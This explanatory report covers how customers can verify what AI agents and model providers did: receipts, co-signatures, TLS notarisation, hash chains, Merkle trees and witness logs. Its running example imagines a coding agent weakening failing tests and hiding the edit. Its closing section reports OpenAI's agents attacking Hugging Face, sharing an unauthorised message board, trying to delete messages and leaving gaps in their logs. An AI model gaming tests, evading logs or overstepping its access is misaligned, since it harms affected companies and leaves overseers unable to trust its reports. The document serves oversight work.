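A receipt is about what a tool did. Some customers also want to know which model produced the text, for example because they pay for a large model and suspect that the provider runs a smaller one. Protected hardware can answer this if the model itself runs inside, which normally requires a graphics processor with such protection, like NVIDIA's H100. Forough and colleagues list the slowdown for large models as an open problem. (The overhead that Jin and colleagues measured does not help here, because their model ran elsewhere.) Three other methods need no protected hardware:

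| Method | What the checker needs | Where the cost falls | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and a public commitment to the model | On the provider, who makes the proof | Exact |
| Activation fingerprint | The same model, the prompt and the reply | One pass of the model over the finished text | Match within a tolerance |
| Replay | The same model, the prompt and the settings | One more generation for each reply checked | Match within a tolerance |

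To make a zero-knowledge proof, the provider turns the computation into a large set of equations and proves that it knows a solution, without revealing the model's weights. Checking the proof is fast, taking 13.8 milliseconds in the zero-knowledge version of Zhou's framework, compared with 97 microseconds in the version that uses ordinary signatures and hashes. Neither figure includes making the proof, which takes much more computation because a large model performs billions of multiplications for every word. Jin and colleagues call such proofs "prohibitive" and present protected hardware as the efficient alternative.

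Activation fingerprints require much less computation. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing each word. In schemes such as TOPLOC, the provider stores a compact record of some of them with the reply. A checker who has the same model runs it over the prompt and reply and compares the resulting activations with the record. This is faster than regenerating the reply, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to generate a new one word by word.

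Replay means giving the model the same input again and comparing the outputs. The outputs may differ even when everyone is honest, because rounding depends on the hardware and on what else the machine is processing. Zhou made 15,120 comparisons with nine models from seven providers and found that repeatability differed by a factor of 5.8. A checker has to allow larger differences for a less repeatable model, and a provider could hide a similar but cheaper model within that allowance.

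A checker can save money by replaying a random sample. If a fraction ε of the replies comes from a different model, and replay exposes every one of them, then *n* checks will all pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. If the checker accepts a probability α of being fooled, *n* passed checks give Zhou's bound:

```
ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

If 100 checks all pass, an outsider can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3.0% of replies were substituted. With 1,000 passed checks, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The bound fails if the provider can predict which replies will be checked, or if a substitute sometimes passes. Zhou shows that in a chain of agents, one agent in the middle whose work nobody can verify breaks the verification for all agents after it.

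Fingerprints and replay both require the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't run either check alone. The customer could send the prompt to the provider again and compare the outputs, but a provider that always substitutes a smaller model would pass.

### Does a correct computation make the answer true?

Basu objects to zero-knowledge proofs because a model can run correctly and still output a false statement. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to fingerprints, replay and running a model in protected hardware. These methods are all still useful against a provider who substitutes a cheaper model, which a tool receipt would not reveal.

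The objection is weaker when the proof covers a different computation, such as a run of the test suite. A proof that these tests, run on commit 8e21f0, give 412 passes would directly support the agent's claim, and the customer would not have to trust the operator or a chip maker. Software exists that can prove the execution of ordinary programs, including test suites, and Zhou describes a system called BAID that uses such software to authenticate an agent's code. The tests would have to give the same result every time and use no outside services, and large suites would probably take too much computation to prove.

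Such a proof also cannot cover a web search or a payment. The website's reply is an input to the computation, so the proof can show that the runtime processed the reply correctly but not that the website sent it.

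## Can someone other than the operator sign the record?

The website could sign its own reply, and an outsider could then check the signature without trusting the agent's operator. Figuera proposes this for every service an agent calls. The argument starts from the difference between an agent's operator and its owner, the person the agent acts for.

Suppose an investor rents a trading agent from a company, and the agent buys 1,000 shares through a broker at $50.00 each. The company reports a price of $50.40 and keeps the $400 difference. Unless protected hardware attests the runtime, the company can sign a receipt for the false price. The broker knows the real price and has its own key, so its signature would be better evidence of what the shares cost.

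Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location. They encrypt each report so that only the tag's owner can read it. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent is like the tag and the services it calls are like the phones.

### Sello step by step

1. **Authorization.** The agent carries a token, a signed permission that it shows to each service. The token contains the investor's public encryption key, and the token's issuer signs all of it.
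2. **The call.** The agent sends the order with the token. The broker checks the issuer's signature, then carries out the order or refuses it.
3. **The receipt.** The broker records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome (success, error or denied) and the time. It encrypts this record with the key from the token and signs the result with its own key.
4. **Publication.** The broker sends the receipt to a transparency log, which returns a proof that it has added the entry.
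5. **Retrieval.** The investor hashes the token and asks the log for every entry with that hash. For each one, the investor checks the log's proof, looks up the broker's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record.

Leaving out version numbers, the receipt looks like this:

```
header  = service's key identifier ‖ SHA-256(token) ‖ address of the log
c       = Encrypt( owner's public key, record )
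receipt = header ‖ c ‖ Sign( service's private key, header ‖ c )
```

Because the receipts are encrypted, they can be stored in a public log. But the broker has no directory for looking up the investor's key, and it can't ask the agent, because a dishonest company would supply its own key and the investor could never read the receipts. Putting the investor's key in the token solves this, since changing the key invalidates the issuer's signature. Figuera found no earlier protocol that does this with an encryption key. The method works only if the company does not control the issuer.

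The basic record holds hashes, so the investor could not learn from it that the price was $50.00. The investor could ask the company for the broker's reply and check it against the hash. A false reply would not match, but the mismatch would not reveal the true price. The format also allows extra fields, and a broker could put the price in one of them.

The header stays readable to everyone. Every service that has received the token can hash it, find the agent's other receipts in the log, and see from the key identifiers which other services the agent uses. A separate token for each service would prevent this, though the investor would have to track more tokens.

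Figuera measured the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop with a mock log, so the times exclude the delay in reaching a real one. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the order's size. An owner checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would need about 32 seconds.

### Why a service would sign

Sello's obstacle is therefore a lack of incentive rather than the overhead of its cryptography. Figuera writes that no services have adopted it in 2026, and that they currently have no reason to sign. That might change if payment systems for agents paid only services that send receipts, if customers paid more for services that sign, or if regulators required signing. The EU's AI Act already provides for automatic logging by high-risk systems, though it does not prescribe a receipt format. Payment systems seem the most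 promising route, because payment companies already have to settle disputes about who ordered what.

A service can also sign a false receipt. If the broker takes half of the $400, it will sign for $50.40, and the investor cannot detect this from the receipt. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from every service that took part, such as the bank that paid for the shares, because all of them would have to join in the fraud. They could still collude, and many actions involve only one outside service. A service acting alone can also sign the same event twice, and the duplicate rule described earlier catches only some of these cases.

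The investor also has to trust the registry of service keys, because whoever controls it could list a false key for the broker. The current registry is a signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap. An investor who loses the decryption key can no longer access any past receipts.

### Actions that no outside service sees

When a coding agent runs 412 tests on the operator's machine, no other company takes part. Under Sello, the company that hosts the code could sign a receipt for commit 8e21f0 when the agent uploads it, but that company didn't see the tests run. No other company takes part when the agent reads a file, edits a setting or deletes a folder, either. For these actions, the runtime is often the only party that can sign, so a customer who distrusts the operator has to rely on attested hardware or repeat the work.

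The operator can sometimes have an outside party sign the record. For example, a hosted test service could fetch the commit itself, run the tests and sign the result with its own key. The customer would then have a result signed by the party that ran the tests, but the operator would have to pay for the service and show it the code.

A runtime also records calls to services that don't issue receipts, and can record calls it blocked before they left the machine. It makes sense for an operator to sign everything at the runtime and ask for outside signatures on the highest-stakes calls, such as payments. Figuera proposes comparing service receipts with the agent's own activity log, and the same comparison works with runtime receipts. If the runtime recorded $50.40 and the broker recorded $50.00, the investor knows at least one record is false.

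### Two signatures on one record

Sello protects the investor from the company, but the broker could still invent an order that the agent never placed. A signature from the agent's side would make this harder.

xkumakichi's proposed XAIP format has a place for a second signature from the caller, the party that delegated the task, rather than from the called service. An operator can therefore use XAIP without needing any outside service to take part.

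After the tool call, the executor (the software that made the call) signs the record and sends its canonical form to a signing program on the caller's side, where the caller's private key stays. Before signing, the caller should check that the record names the caller and describes a task it delegated, by comparing the tool name and recomputing the input hash. A caller that skips these checks is a signing oracle, meaning it signs whatever it receives, and its signature shows only that it received the record.

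The second signature is most useful when the two parties want different things. Suppose a customer pays an operator for each test run. The operator gains by overcounting runs, and the customer gains by undercounting them. If both sign a receipt for a run, the operator can show that the customer accepted it as one it had ordered, and the customer can show which input the operator agreed it had received. Neither can quietly change the record later. xkumakichi suggests that payment systems could require the second signature above a certain amount.

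However, the customer's signature adds little support for the result. The customer did not watch the tests, so it cannot independently confirm the 412 passes without rerunning the tests. xkumakichi states that a co-signature does not imply that the caller checked the output, the duration or the outcome. An earlier abstract of the draft claimed that co-signing prevents one party from fabricating a receipt, but xkumakichi withdrew that claim in June 2026. If the same company controls both keys, the second signature adds no further assurance.

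The caller also has an advantage because it signs after the work is finished. If it dislikes the result, it can decline to sign, leaving only the executor's signature on the receipt, and later dispute the bill. An operator worried about this could ask the caller to sign the request before the work starts.

Signet, a project by William Hou that adds signing to MCP, has both ends of a call sign. According to Figuera, the MCP server has had its own key since version 0.4 and signs a receipt for its response. In the share purchase, the company's runtime and the broker would both see the same order and reply. The broker would refuse to sign for $50.40 because its accounts show $50.00, and the company would refuse to sign for an order it never placed. Each signature is convincing because a false record would harm the signer. This doesn't protect the investor if the company and the broker share the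 profit from a false record.

A separate key for the MCP server also achieves little if the server runs on the operator's own laptop, as many do. Figuera's comparison of projects lists Signet as lacking a signature from the receiving service, which seems to conflict with the description of Signet's server key. Figuera does not explain the listing, but it may be because servers often run locally.

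### When the website does not sign

Most websites are unlikely to sign anything for an agent's owner soon. They present a certificate when a client connects over TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, but TLS does not sign the pages that follow. TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains that the website and the client protect the data with a key that both of them hold. As the client, the runtime could therefore change a price of $50.00 to $50.40 and compute a valid checksum for it.

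*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a modified protocol, TLS-N, that signs the data, but every website would have to upgrade. TLSNotary, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, leaves the website unchanged. It keeps the runtime from holding the complete key until the runtime can no longer alter the reply. Roughly, it works like this:

1. The runtime connects to the website and carries out the opening handshake together with a second party, the notary. Each of them ends up with a share of the session secret, and neither can compute the keys alone. The website sees an ordinary connection.
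2. The two encrypt the request by two-party computation, a technique for calculating a result from two private inputs without either party showing its input to the other. The notary never sees the request in readable form.
3. The encrypted reply arrives. The runtime commits to it, which fixes exactly which bytes it received, and only then gets what it needs to unlock it.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange. The runtime can later show a customer selected parts, and the customer checks them against the notary's signature and the website's certificate.

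A customer who is online during the session can take the notary's place, and TLSNotary treats a separate notary as an optional convenience. TLSNotary (2026) stresses that anyone who checks the record afterwards has to trust the notary. A notary that colludes with the operator can sign an exchange that never happened, so the investor, rather than the trading company, should choose the notary.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method that the project added in April 2026. The runtime makes a normal TLS connection, but all its traffic passes through the notary, which records the encrypted data but cannot read it. Afterwards, the runtime gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret matching the recorded handshake and that the recorded reply is encrypted with keys derived from that secret. The runtime holds the complete keys throughout, so this method depends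 on the notary having reached the real website. An attacker who controls the network between the notary and the website could redirect the notary to a fake site. The notary also learns which website the runtime visited, which the shared-key method can hide.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two methods for a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte reply, running outside a browser:

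| Simulated connection | Shared key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Home cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The shared-key method is slow mainly because the runtime has to upload about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material before the handshake starts. The upload takes about 52 seconds on a 5-megabit connection and about one second at 1 gigabit. Many agents run in data centres with fast connections, so this stronger method would often add only a few seconds per call. That delay is acceptable when an agent fetches a price that a large order depends on, but an agent that reads 200 pages would wait more than ten minutes, even at 1 gigabit.

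TLSNotary recommends the shared-key method where websites block data-centre addresses, because the user's own device makes the connection. A runtime in a data centre loses this advantage, since its connections come from a data-centre address with either method.

Longer replies take more time because the runtime normally proves each part it reveals without exposing the rest. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) describes a shortcut that skips this proof when the whole reply can be public, as with a share price, so the reply's length hardly affects the time taken.

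TLSNotary is still in development, and PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops it, planned a production release for the second half of 2026. The proxy method's proofs are built for TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. PSE lists full support for TLS 1.3 as paused, so TLSNotary does not yet work with websites that accept only the newer version. *TrustedARI* (2026) applies the same kind of key sharing to TLS 1.3, between an agent and a service that routes its requests.

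The main alternative is protected hardware. Town Crier, one of the systems in the survey, fetches the page from inside a trusted execution environment, which then attests to what arrived. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks from a TLSNotary-style protocol to Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. This cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary acknowledges that it is not neutral, but it correctly points out that Peer's users now have to trust the chip and its vendor. An operator whose runtime is already in such an environment can attest web replies the same way, as long as the TLS connection ends inside it.

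With any of these methods, the customer learns only that a particular website sent particular bytes, which may be wrong or out of date. But unlike Sello, these methods don't need the website's cooperation. If a payment company answers "payment accepted", a notary can attest to that answer even if the company doesn't support receipts.

### The model provider as signer

Many operators rent their language model from another company, and that provider takes part in every turn of the agent. The provider could therefore sign a statement that its model asked for `make test` at 14:02. This would settle a dispute that a dishonest operator's own receipts cannot, namely whether the model requested a harmful command or the operator ran it and blamed the model. (The operator also writes most of the instructions, so the signature would have to cover the whole conversation to show why the model asked.)

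The provider does not see the tests run, but the runtime sends their output back to the model in the next turn, so the provider could also sign that the runtime reported "412 passed, 0 failed". This would only prove what the operator reported, and the operator may have lied to the model as well. But if the operator later showed a customer a different log, it would not match the signed record.

Some providers also run tools on their own machines, such as web search or a sandbox for code. If the tests run in the provider's sandbox, the provider observes the result directly and could sign for it like any other service. But the provider has an interest in the result, since a record full of failed tests would make its model look bad.

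Some providers already sign part of this material, but for their own use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of four providers. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, including reasoning that leads to a tool call. When a developer returns a block in a later turn, Anthropic's servers check that Claude wrote it. Google does the same for Gemini 3, and its signatures also cover the tool request. Gemini 3 Pro does not continue if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that tool requests have the right format but does not sign them, and Amazon keeps audit logs without signing each call.

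Anthropic and Google offer what Ansari calls provider-authenticated continuity, which lets the provider check that nobody altered its model's earlier output between turns. An investor or auditor needs third-party-verifiable provenance, which would let anyone confirm which model requested which tool with which arguments. None of the four providers offers it. Ansari still rates tool-call signing as "currently deployable" because the scale measures whether a commercial component exists, not whether outsiders can rely on it. A second rater placed it one step lower, which seems fairer for checking receipts, since a signature that only the provider can check doesn't help a customer.

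Existing cryptography would be enough to close the gap. *AEX* (2026) proposes that the company behind a model's interface sign a statement linking a commitment to the request with a commitment to the output. An intermediary that changes the request adds a signed entry for the change, so a customer can trace the changes. The signature does not prove which model produced the output, so a provider could still substitute a cheaper one.

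An operator could use a notary without the provider's cooperation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the TLSNotary approach to an agent's connections to any remote interface, including a model's. But notarizing every turn of a long job with the shared-key method would probably be too slow, because the runtime sends the whole conversation so far with each turn. For a coding agent, that can be hundreds of kilobytes, while TLSNotary's published timings use a 1-kilobyte request.

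### Signers compared

| Signer | What it can observe | Whom it protects against | Who can still deceive the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's runtime | Every call that passes through it, including local commands | The agent | The operator |
| Runtime in attested hardware | The same calls, but results from outside only as messages | The agent, and an operator who alters the runtime | An operator who feeds it false data or attacks the hardware |
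| Called service, as in Sello | The calls it receives and its own replies | The agent and the operator | The service, alone or with the operator |
| Delegating caller, as a second signer in XAIP | The task it handed over | An executor that invents or changes the task | The executor, about the result |
| Runtime and called service together, as in Signet | The same request and reply, from both ends | Either of the two acting alone | Both acting together |
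| Notary, as in TLSNotary | That a particular website sent particular bytes | An operator that invents a reply | The website, or a notary that colludes with the operator |
| Model provider | The model's tool requests, and the outputs that the runtime reports back | An operator that invents a request or later changes its account | The operator, about what the tool really returned; the provider, about its model |

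## How would a missing action be noticed?

A reader usually receives receipts as a set, and whoever signs them, the set can be wrong in three ways: someone altered a receipt, someone deleted one, or the agent did something that no signer recorded. Signatures on individual receipts expose only alterations, and only those made by someone without the key.

Suppose the coding agent's job produced five receipts:

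1. `make test`: 397 passed, 15 failed
2. Edit to the login code
3. Edit to the 15 failing tests
4. `make test`: 412 passed, 0 failed
5. Commit 8e21f0

If somebody removes the third of five signed records, the other four signatures still verify. The developer then reads that the agent found and fixed a bug, with no hint that it may only have weakened the tests.

### Sequence numbers and hash chains

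The simplest precaution is for the runtime to number the receipts in each session and sign the number with the rest of each receipt. A developer who gets receipts 1, 2, 4 and 5 then knows that receipt 3 is missing. But the number does not depend on the receipt's content, so someone with the signing key could substitute another receipt 3 that records a harmless action, without changing the others.

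A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones:

```
h_0 = SHA-256( label ‖ session_id )
h_i = SHA-256( label ‖ i ‖ h_(i−1) ‖ SHA-256(receipt_i) )
s_i = Sign( sk, h_i )
```

Each log entry holds the number *i*, the receipt, the previous hash, the new hash and the signature. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing, removing or reordering any of the five receipts would change the latest hash, h_5.

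Maxwell's proxy keeps a log of this kind. It signs each receipt and then signs the log entry separately. The second signature covers the entry's number, the session, the receipt's hash, and the chain's hash before and after the entry. The proxy locks the file for each entry because two programs writing at once could build on the same previous hash and fork the chain. In a test with four parallel threads, 100 entries formed one unbroken chain.

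The table shows which changes to the five-receipt log a verifier would notice:

| Change | Signatures on single receipts | Numbered hash chain | Chain, with the count and latest hash kept by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key alters receipt 3 | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Someone without the key removes receipt 3 | Missed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Someone without the key removes receipt 5 | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
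| Someone with the key removes receipt 3 and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
| The agent edits the tests by a route outside the runtime | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If an intruder without the key removes the third entry, the verifier finds the second entry, whose hash is h_2, followed by an entry numbered 4 that lists h_3 as the previous hash. To hide the gap, the intruder would have to renumber that entry and replace h_3 with h_2. This would change the entry's own hash, so its signature would fail and the previous hash listed in the last entry would no longer match.

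An operator who holds the signing key can hide the test edit by keeping the first two entries, renumbering the last two as 3 and 4, recomputing their hashes and signing them again. The new four-entry log passes every check, and making it takes well under a second.

Anyone who can write to an unsigned hash chain can delete an action and recompute the later hashes so that the chain still verifies. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and records its actions in a hash chain. Anyone can check the chain without a key, but the article warns that whoever holds the file can delete an embarrassing day's entries and reseal the rest.

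Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes the last of five entries, the other four still have genuine signatures, and none of them refers to the missing one. An agent with write access to the log could do this without any key. The runtime can make the deletion visible by adding a closing entry, such as "job ended after five calls", so that a log without one looks unfinished. But a crash also leaves a log without a closing entry, so a missing one doesn't prove deletion.

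To catch a cut or a rebuilt chain, someone outside the operator's control, called a witness, has to keep the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness has recorded five entries and the latest hash h_5, a log with four entries is too short. The operator could add an invented fifth receipt to the rebuilt log, but its latest hash would not match h_5.

An operator can also run its own witness, but as Help Net Security points out, this proves nothing to a customer. (Kuan hopes to fund the project with a hosted witness service.) A witness protects entries only up to the last values it collected. If it collects them on the hour, the operator can still rewrite the 14:02 test run until 15:00.

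### Merkle trees

To check one early receipt against the latest hash of a chain, a verifier needs the hash of every later receipt. In a log with a million entries, that can mean 32 megabytes of hashes. A Merkle tree gives the same assurance with far less data. It combines the hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, is left. For the five receipts, it looks like this:

```
L_i    = SHA-256( 0 ‖ receipt_i )
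N_12   = SHA-256( 1 ‖ L_1 ‖ L_2 )
N_34   = SHA-256( 1 ‖ L_3 ‖ L_4 )
N_1234 = SHA-256( 1 ‖ N_12 ‖ N_34 )
root   = SHA-256( 1 ‖ N_1234 ‖ L_5 )
```

The 0 or 1 at the front stops anyone from passing off two joined hashes as a receipt.

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the tree. For the third receipt, it consists of L_4, N_12 and L_5. The verifier hashes the receipt to get L_3, combines that with L_4 to get N_34, combines that with N_12 to get N_1234, and combines that with L_5. If the result equals the root the verifier already trusts, the receipt is in the log.

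A proof for one receipt among a million needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Each further hash doubles the number of receipts the tree can hold, so 21 hashes are enough for two million.

Maxwell tested the inclusion proofs in his own log with 200 signed receipts. All 200 proofs verified, and the program rejected each receipt after he altered it.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose a witness last saw the log when it had three entries, and kept that root. The log now has five, and its operator sends L_3, L_4, N_12 and L_5. The witness uses them to compute both roots:

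```
old root = SHA-256( 1 ‖ N_12 ‖ L_3 )
new root = SHA-256( 1 ‖ SHA-256( 1 ‖ N_12 ‖ SHA-256( 1 ‖ L_3 ‖ L_4 ) ) ‖ L_5 )
```

If both roots match, the first three entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator has dropped the third receipt, it can't find hashes that give both roots without breaking SHA-256. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. The witness doesn't need to store or see the receipts, which helps when they concern confidential work.

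### Transparency logs, witnesses and SCITT

Figuera traces today's transparency logs to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates whose specification dates from 2013. The operator of such a log regularly signs its current root and the number of entries. If an agent operator submits each receipt to the log as it is made, it can't later rebuild its chain of receipts without contradicting entries that someone else holds.

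The log's operator could also cheat by keeping two trees and showing the customer one without the third receipt and an auditor one with it. Each tree would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so the customer and auditor would notice only if they compared roots.

Witnesses can do that comparison for everyone. Each witness checks a consistency proof against the last root it saw and signs the new root only if the proof holds. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If three of five must sign, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Figuera credits the idea to a 2016 protocol called CoSi. The witnesses do not check whether the receipts are true or whether the agent's operator submitted all of them.

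The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) working group is writing common rules for such logs. In its design, someone signs a statement about a product, and a log registers the statement and returns a signed proof of registration. The group calls this proof a "receipt", which readers could mistake for a record of a tool call.

When Figuera surveyed the work in May 2026, the group's architecture and its interface to logs were still Internet-Drafts. One individual draft proposed audit trails for financial trading, and another, AgentROA, would send signed records of agents' calls to SCITT logs. However, a gateway controlled by the operator signs those records, so the log would also preserve any false records the gateway signed.

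### Did the query return everything?

The investor with the rented trading agent queries a log for every receipt that carries the agent's token. The log returns ten, each with a valid inclusion proof, but as Figuera points out, it may hold twenty matching receipts. An inclusion proof shows that a returned receipt is in the log. The investor also needs set-completeness, the property that no matching receipt is missing from the answer.

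The log's operator may have withheld receipts on purpose, or the search may have missed them for more ordinary reasons. Queries to a log use an index stored separately from the tree, and the index can lack entries that the tree contains. Sigstore's Rekor, the log that Sello uses, does not index arbitrary header fields, so it may not support searches by token without extra software. The investor may also have searched a different log from the one the broker used.

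Figuera lists three remedies, none of which the first version of Sello includes:

- **A signed exhaustive answer.** The log signs a statement that these ten receipts are all the matches among its first *N* entries. The investor still has to trust the log, but if an eleventh receipt turns up among those *N* entries, the signed statement is evidence against the log's operator. SCITT's draft interface points in this direction.
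- **A full download.** The investor copies the whole log, recomputes the root, compares it with the one the witnesses signed, and searches the copy. The log's operator then can't hide any entry. At Sello's 467 bytes per receipt, a million receipts take up 467 megabytes, but a public log also holds everyone else's entries.
- **Several independent logs.** The broker submits each receipt to several logs, and the investor queries them all. To hide a receipt, every log that received it would have to withhold it.

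The last of these is awkward to do in Sello's format. Each receipt names one log in its signed header, and the investor must reject a receipt that comes from any other log. The broker would therefore have to sign a separate version for each log, and the investor would have to recognise that the versions record the same event.

A missing action is easier to notice in a runtime's numbered chain, because one signer counts every call in the job. Sello's receipts come from many services with no common counter. Each service could still number its own receipts for a given token, so that an investor who gets the broker's receipts 1 to 6 and 8 knows to ask for receipt 7. These numbers would not reveal that the latest receipt is missing, or that the log has withheld every receipt one service issued.

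### Actions that no signer recorded

These methods protect only the entries that somebody wrote. If the agent edits the tests by a route that the runtime does not observe, the runtime records the second test run as entry 3 and the commit as entry 4. The chain then has no gap, and the witness's count matches the list even though the edit is missing from it.

If every action passes through the runtime (complete mediation), an unbroken chain with an outside count is also a complete list of actions. But the chain can't show that every action passes through the runtime, so a verifier has to establish that from the operator's network rules, accounts and permissions, or from an attestation that covers them.

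**Comparison with other logs** can reveal that an action bypassed the runtime. If a database's log shows that the agent's account deleted a table, but the runtime has no receipt for the call, then either the agent reached the database without going through the runtime or someone else used its password. The comparison works only if the agent has its own account, because otherwise nobody can tell its deletions from the staff's. For local files, the operating system's audit log can serve the same purpose, provided the agent can't change it.

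The reverse mismatch occurs when the agent's own trace contains a call that no service confirms. Figuera concludes that in this case "either the agent is lying or the service is colluding". The cause could also be innocent, since the service may not issue receipts or may not have submitted the one for this call to the log yet.

Such comparisons cover only the services that somebody thinks to check. If an agent opens an account with an unfamiliar hosting company, the company may have a record of it, but the investigator has no reason to ask for that record.

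The hardest case to notice is an agent that leaves no records at all. In Sello, an agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish an idle agent from one that works through other channels. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and suggests countering it with a **heartbeat**, a record sent at fixed intervals whether or not anything happened. The agent's token would name certain services that must each issue one every few seconds, so a gap during a session would be evidence of suppression. The agent's operator could still block the heartbeats on their way to the log. Sending some directly to the owner would help, but Figuera considers that only a partial fix and has not built either mechanism.

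A runtime could also sign a heartbeat entry every minute, such as "no calls since entry 5", and send the entry count and latest hash to a witness. Deleting entries from the end of the log could then hide at most about a minute of work. A missing heartbeat would be a reason to investigate, though the cause may be a network failure. Regular heartbeats show only that the recorder was running, and they would continue even if the agent acted by a route that bypasses it.

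### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had to work out what the agents had done from records not designed for the purpose. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of "the full attacker action log", which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used language models to finish the analysis in hours, and says it would usually take days. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days.

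Later that month, Hugging Face released a longer timeline, which Willison (2026), a software developer, described as extremely detailed. But its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), counts about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The company had retrieved only "some of the agent logs", from an outside machine that the agents had used.

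So the figure of 17,600 is a minimum. The summary does not estimate what share of all the actions it represents, which would be hard without an independent count. Hugging Face could match commands in the agents' logs with entries in its own platform logs, as in the comparison of two records described above. But this would not reveal an action that was missing from the recovered logs and left no trace on the platform.

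Investigators at OpenAI had two separate records and used one to measure the gaps in the other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work there for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The records were about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had shared without permission.

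Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact tool call for 93 messages and only the likely agent for six more. They concluded that their transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With only 100 messages, sampling error alone allows a range of roughly 86% to 97%. Much of the missing activity was lost when agents' containers were reset or transcripts broke off early.

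The same method had already exposed a much larger gap. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an agent in that set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then used a larger sample to estimate that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied the broader collection. Without the message board as a second record, the researchers would have had much less reason to suspect that most of the activity was missing.

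These percentages describe activity on the message board, not the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. They also leave out any agent that joined the attack without using it, because OpenAI chose the broader collection by searching for agents that had used the board.

The board's own record could also have had gaps. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the record materially, but could not rule it out. If an outside witness had regularly received a count and a root hash of the entries, the researchers could have checked the copy against them.

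The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a web server's reply. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A runtime that signed a receipt for each call would have recorded the time directly.

Even a complete set of tool-call receipts would have omitted one of the 100 sampled messages. An agent had started a background process, which posted the message many hours later without another tool call. A receipt would have shown that the agent started the process, but to learn what the process did afterwards, the operator would have had to record its network traffic.
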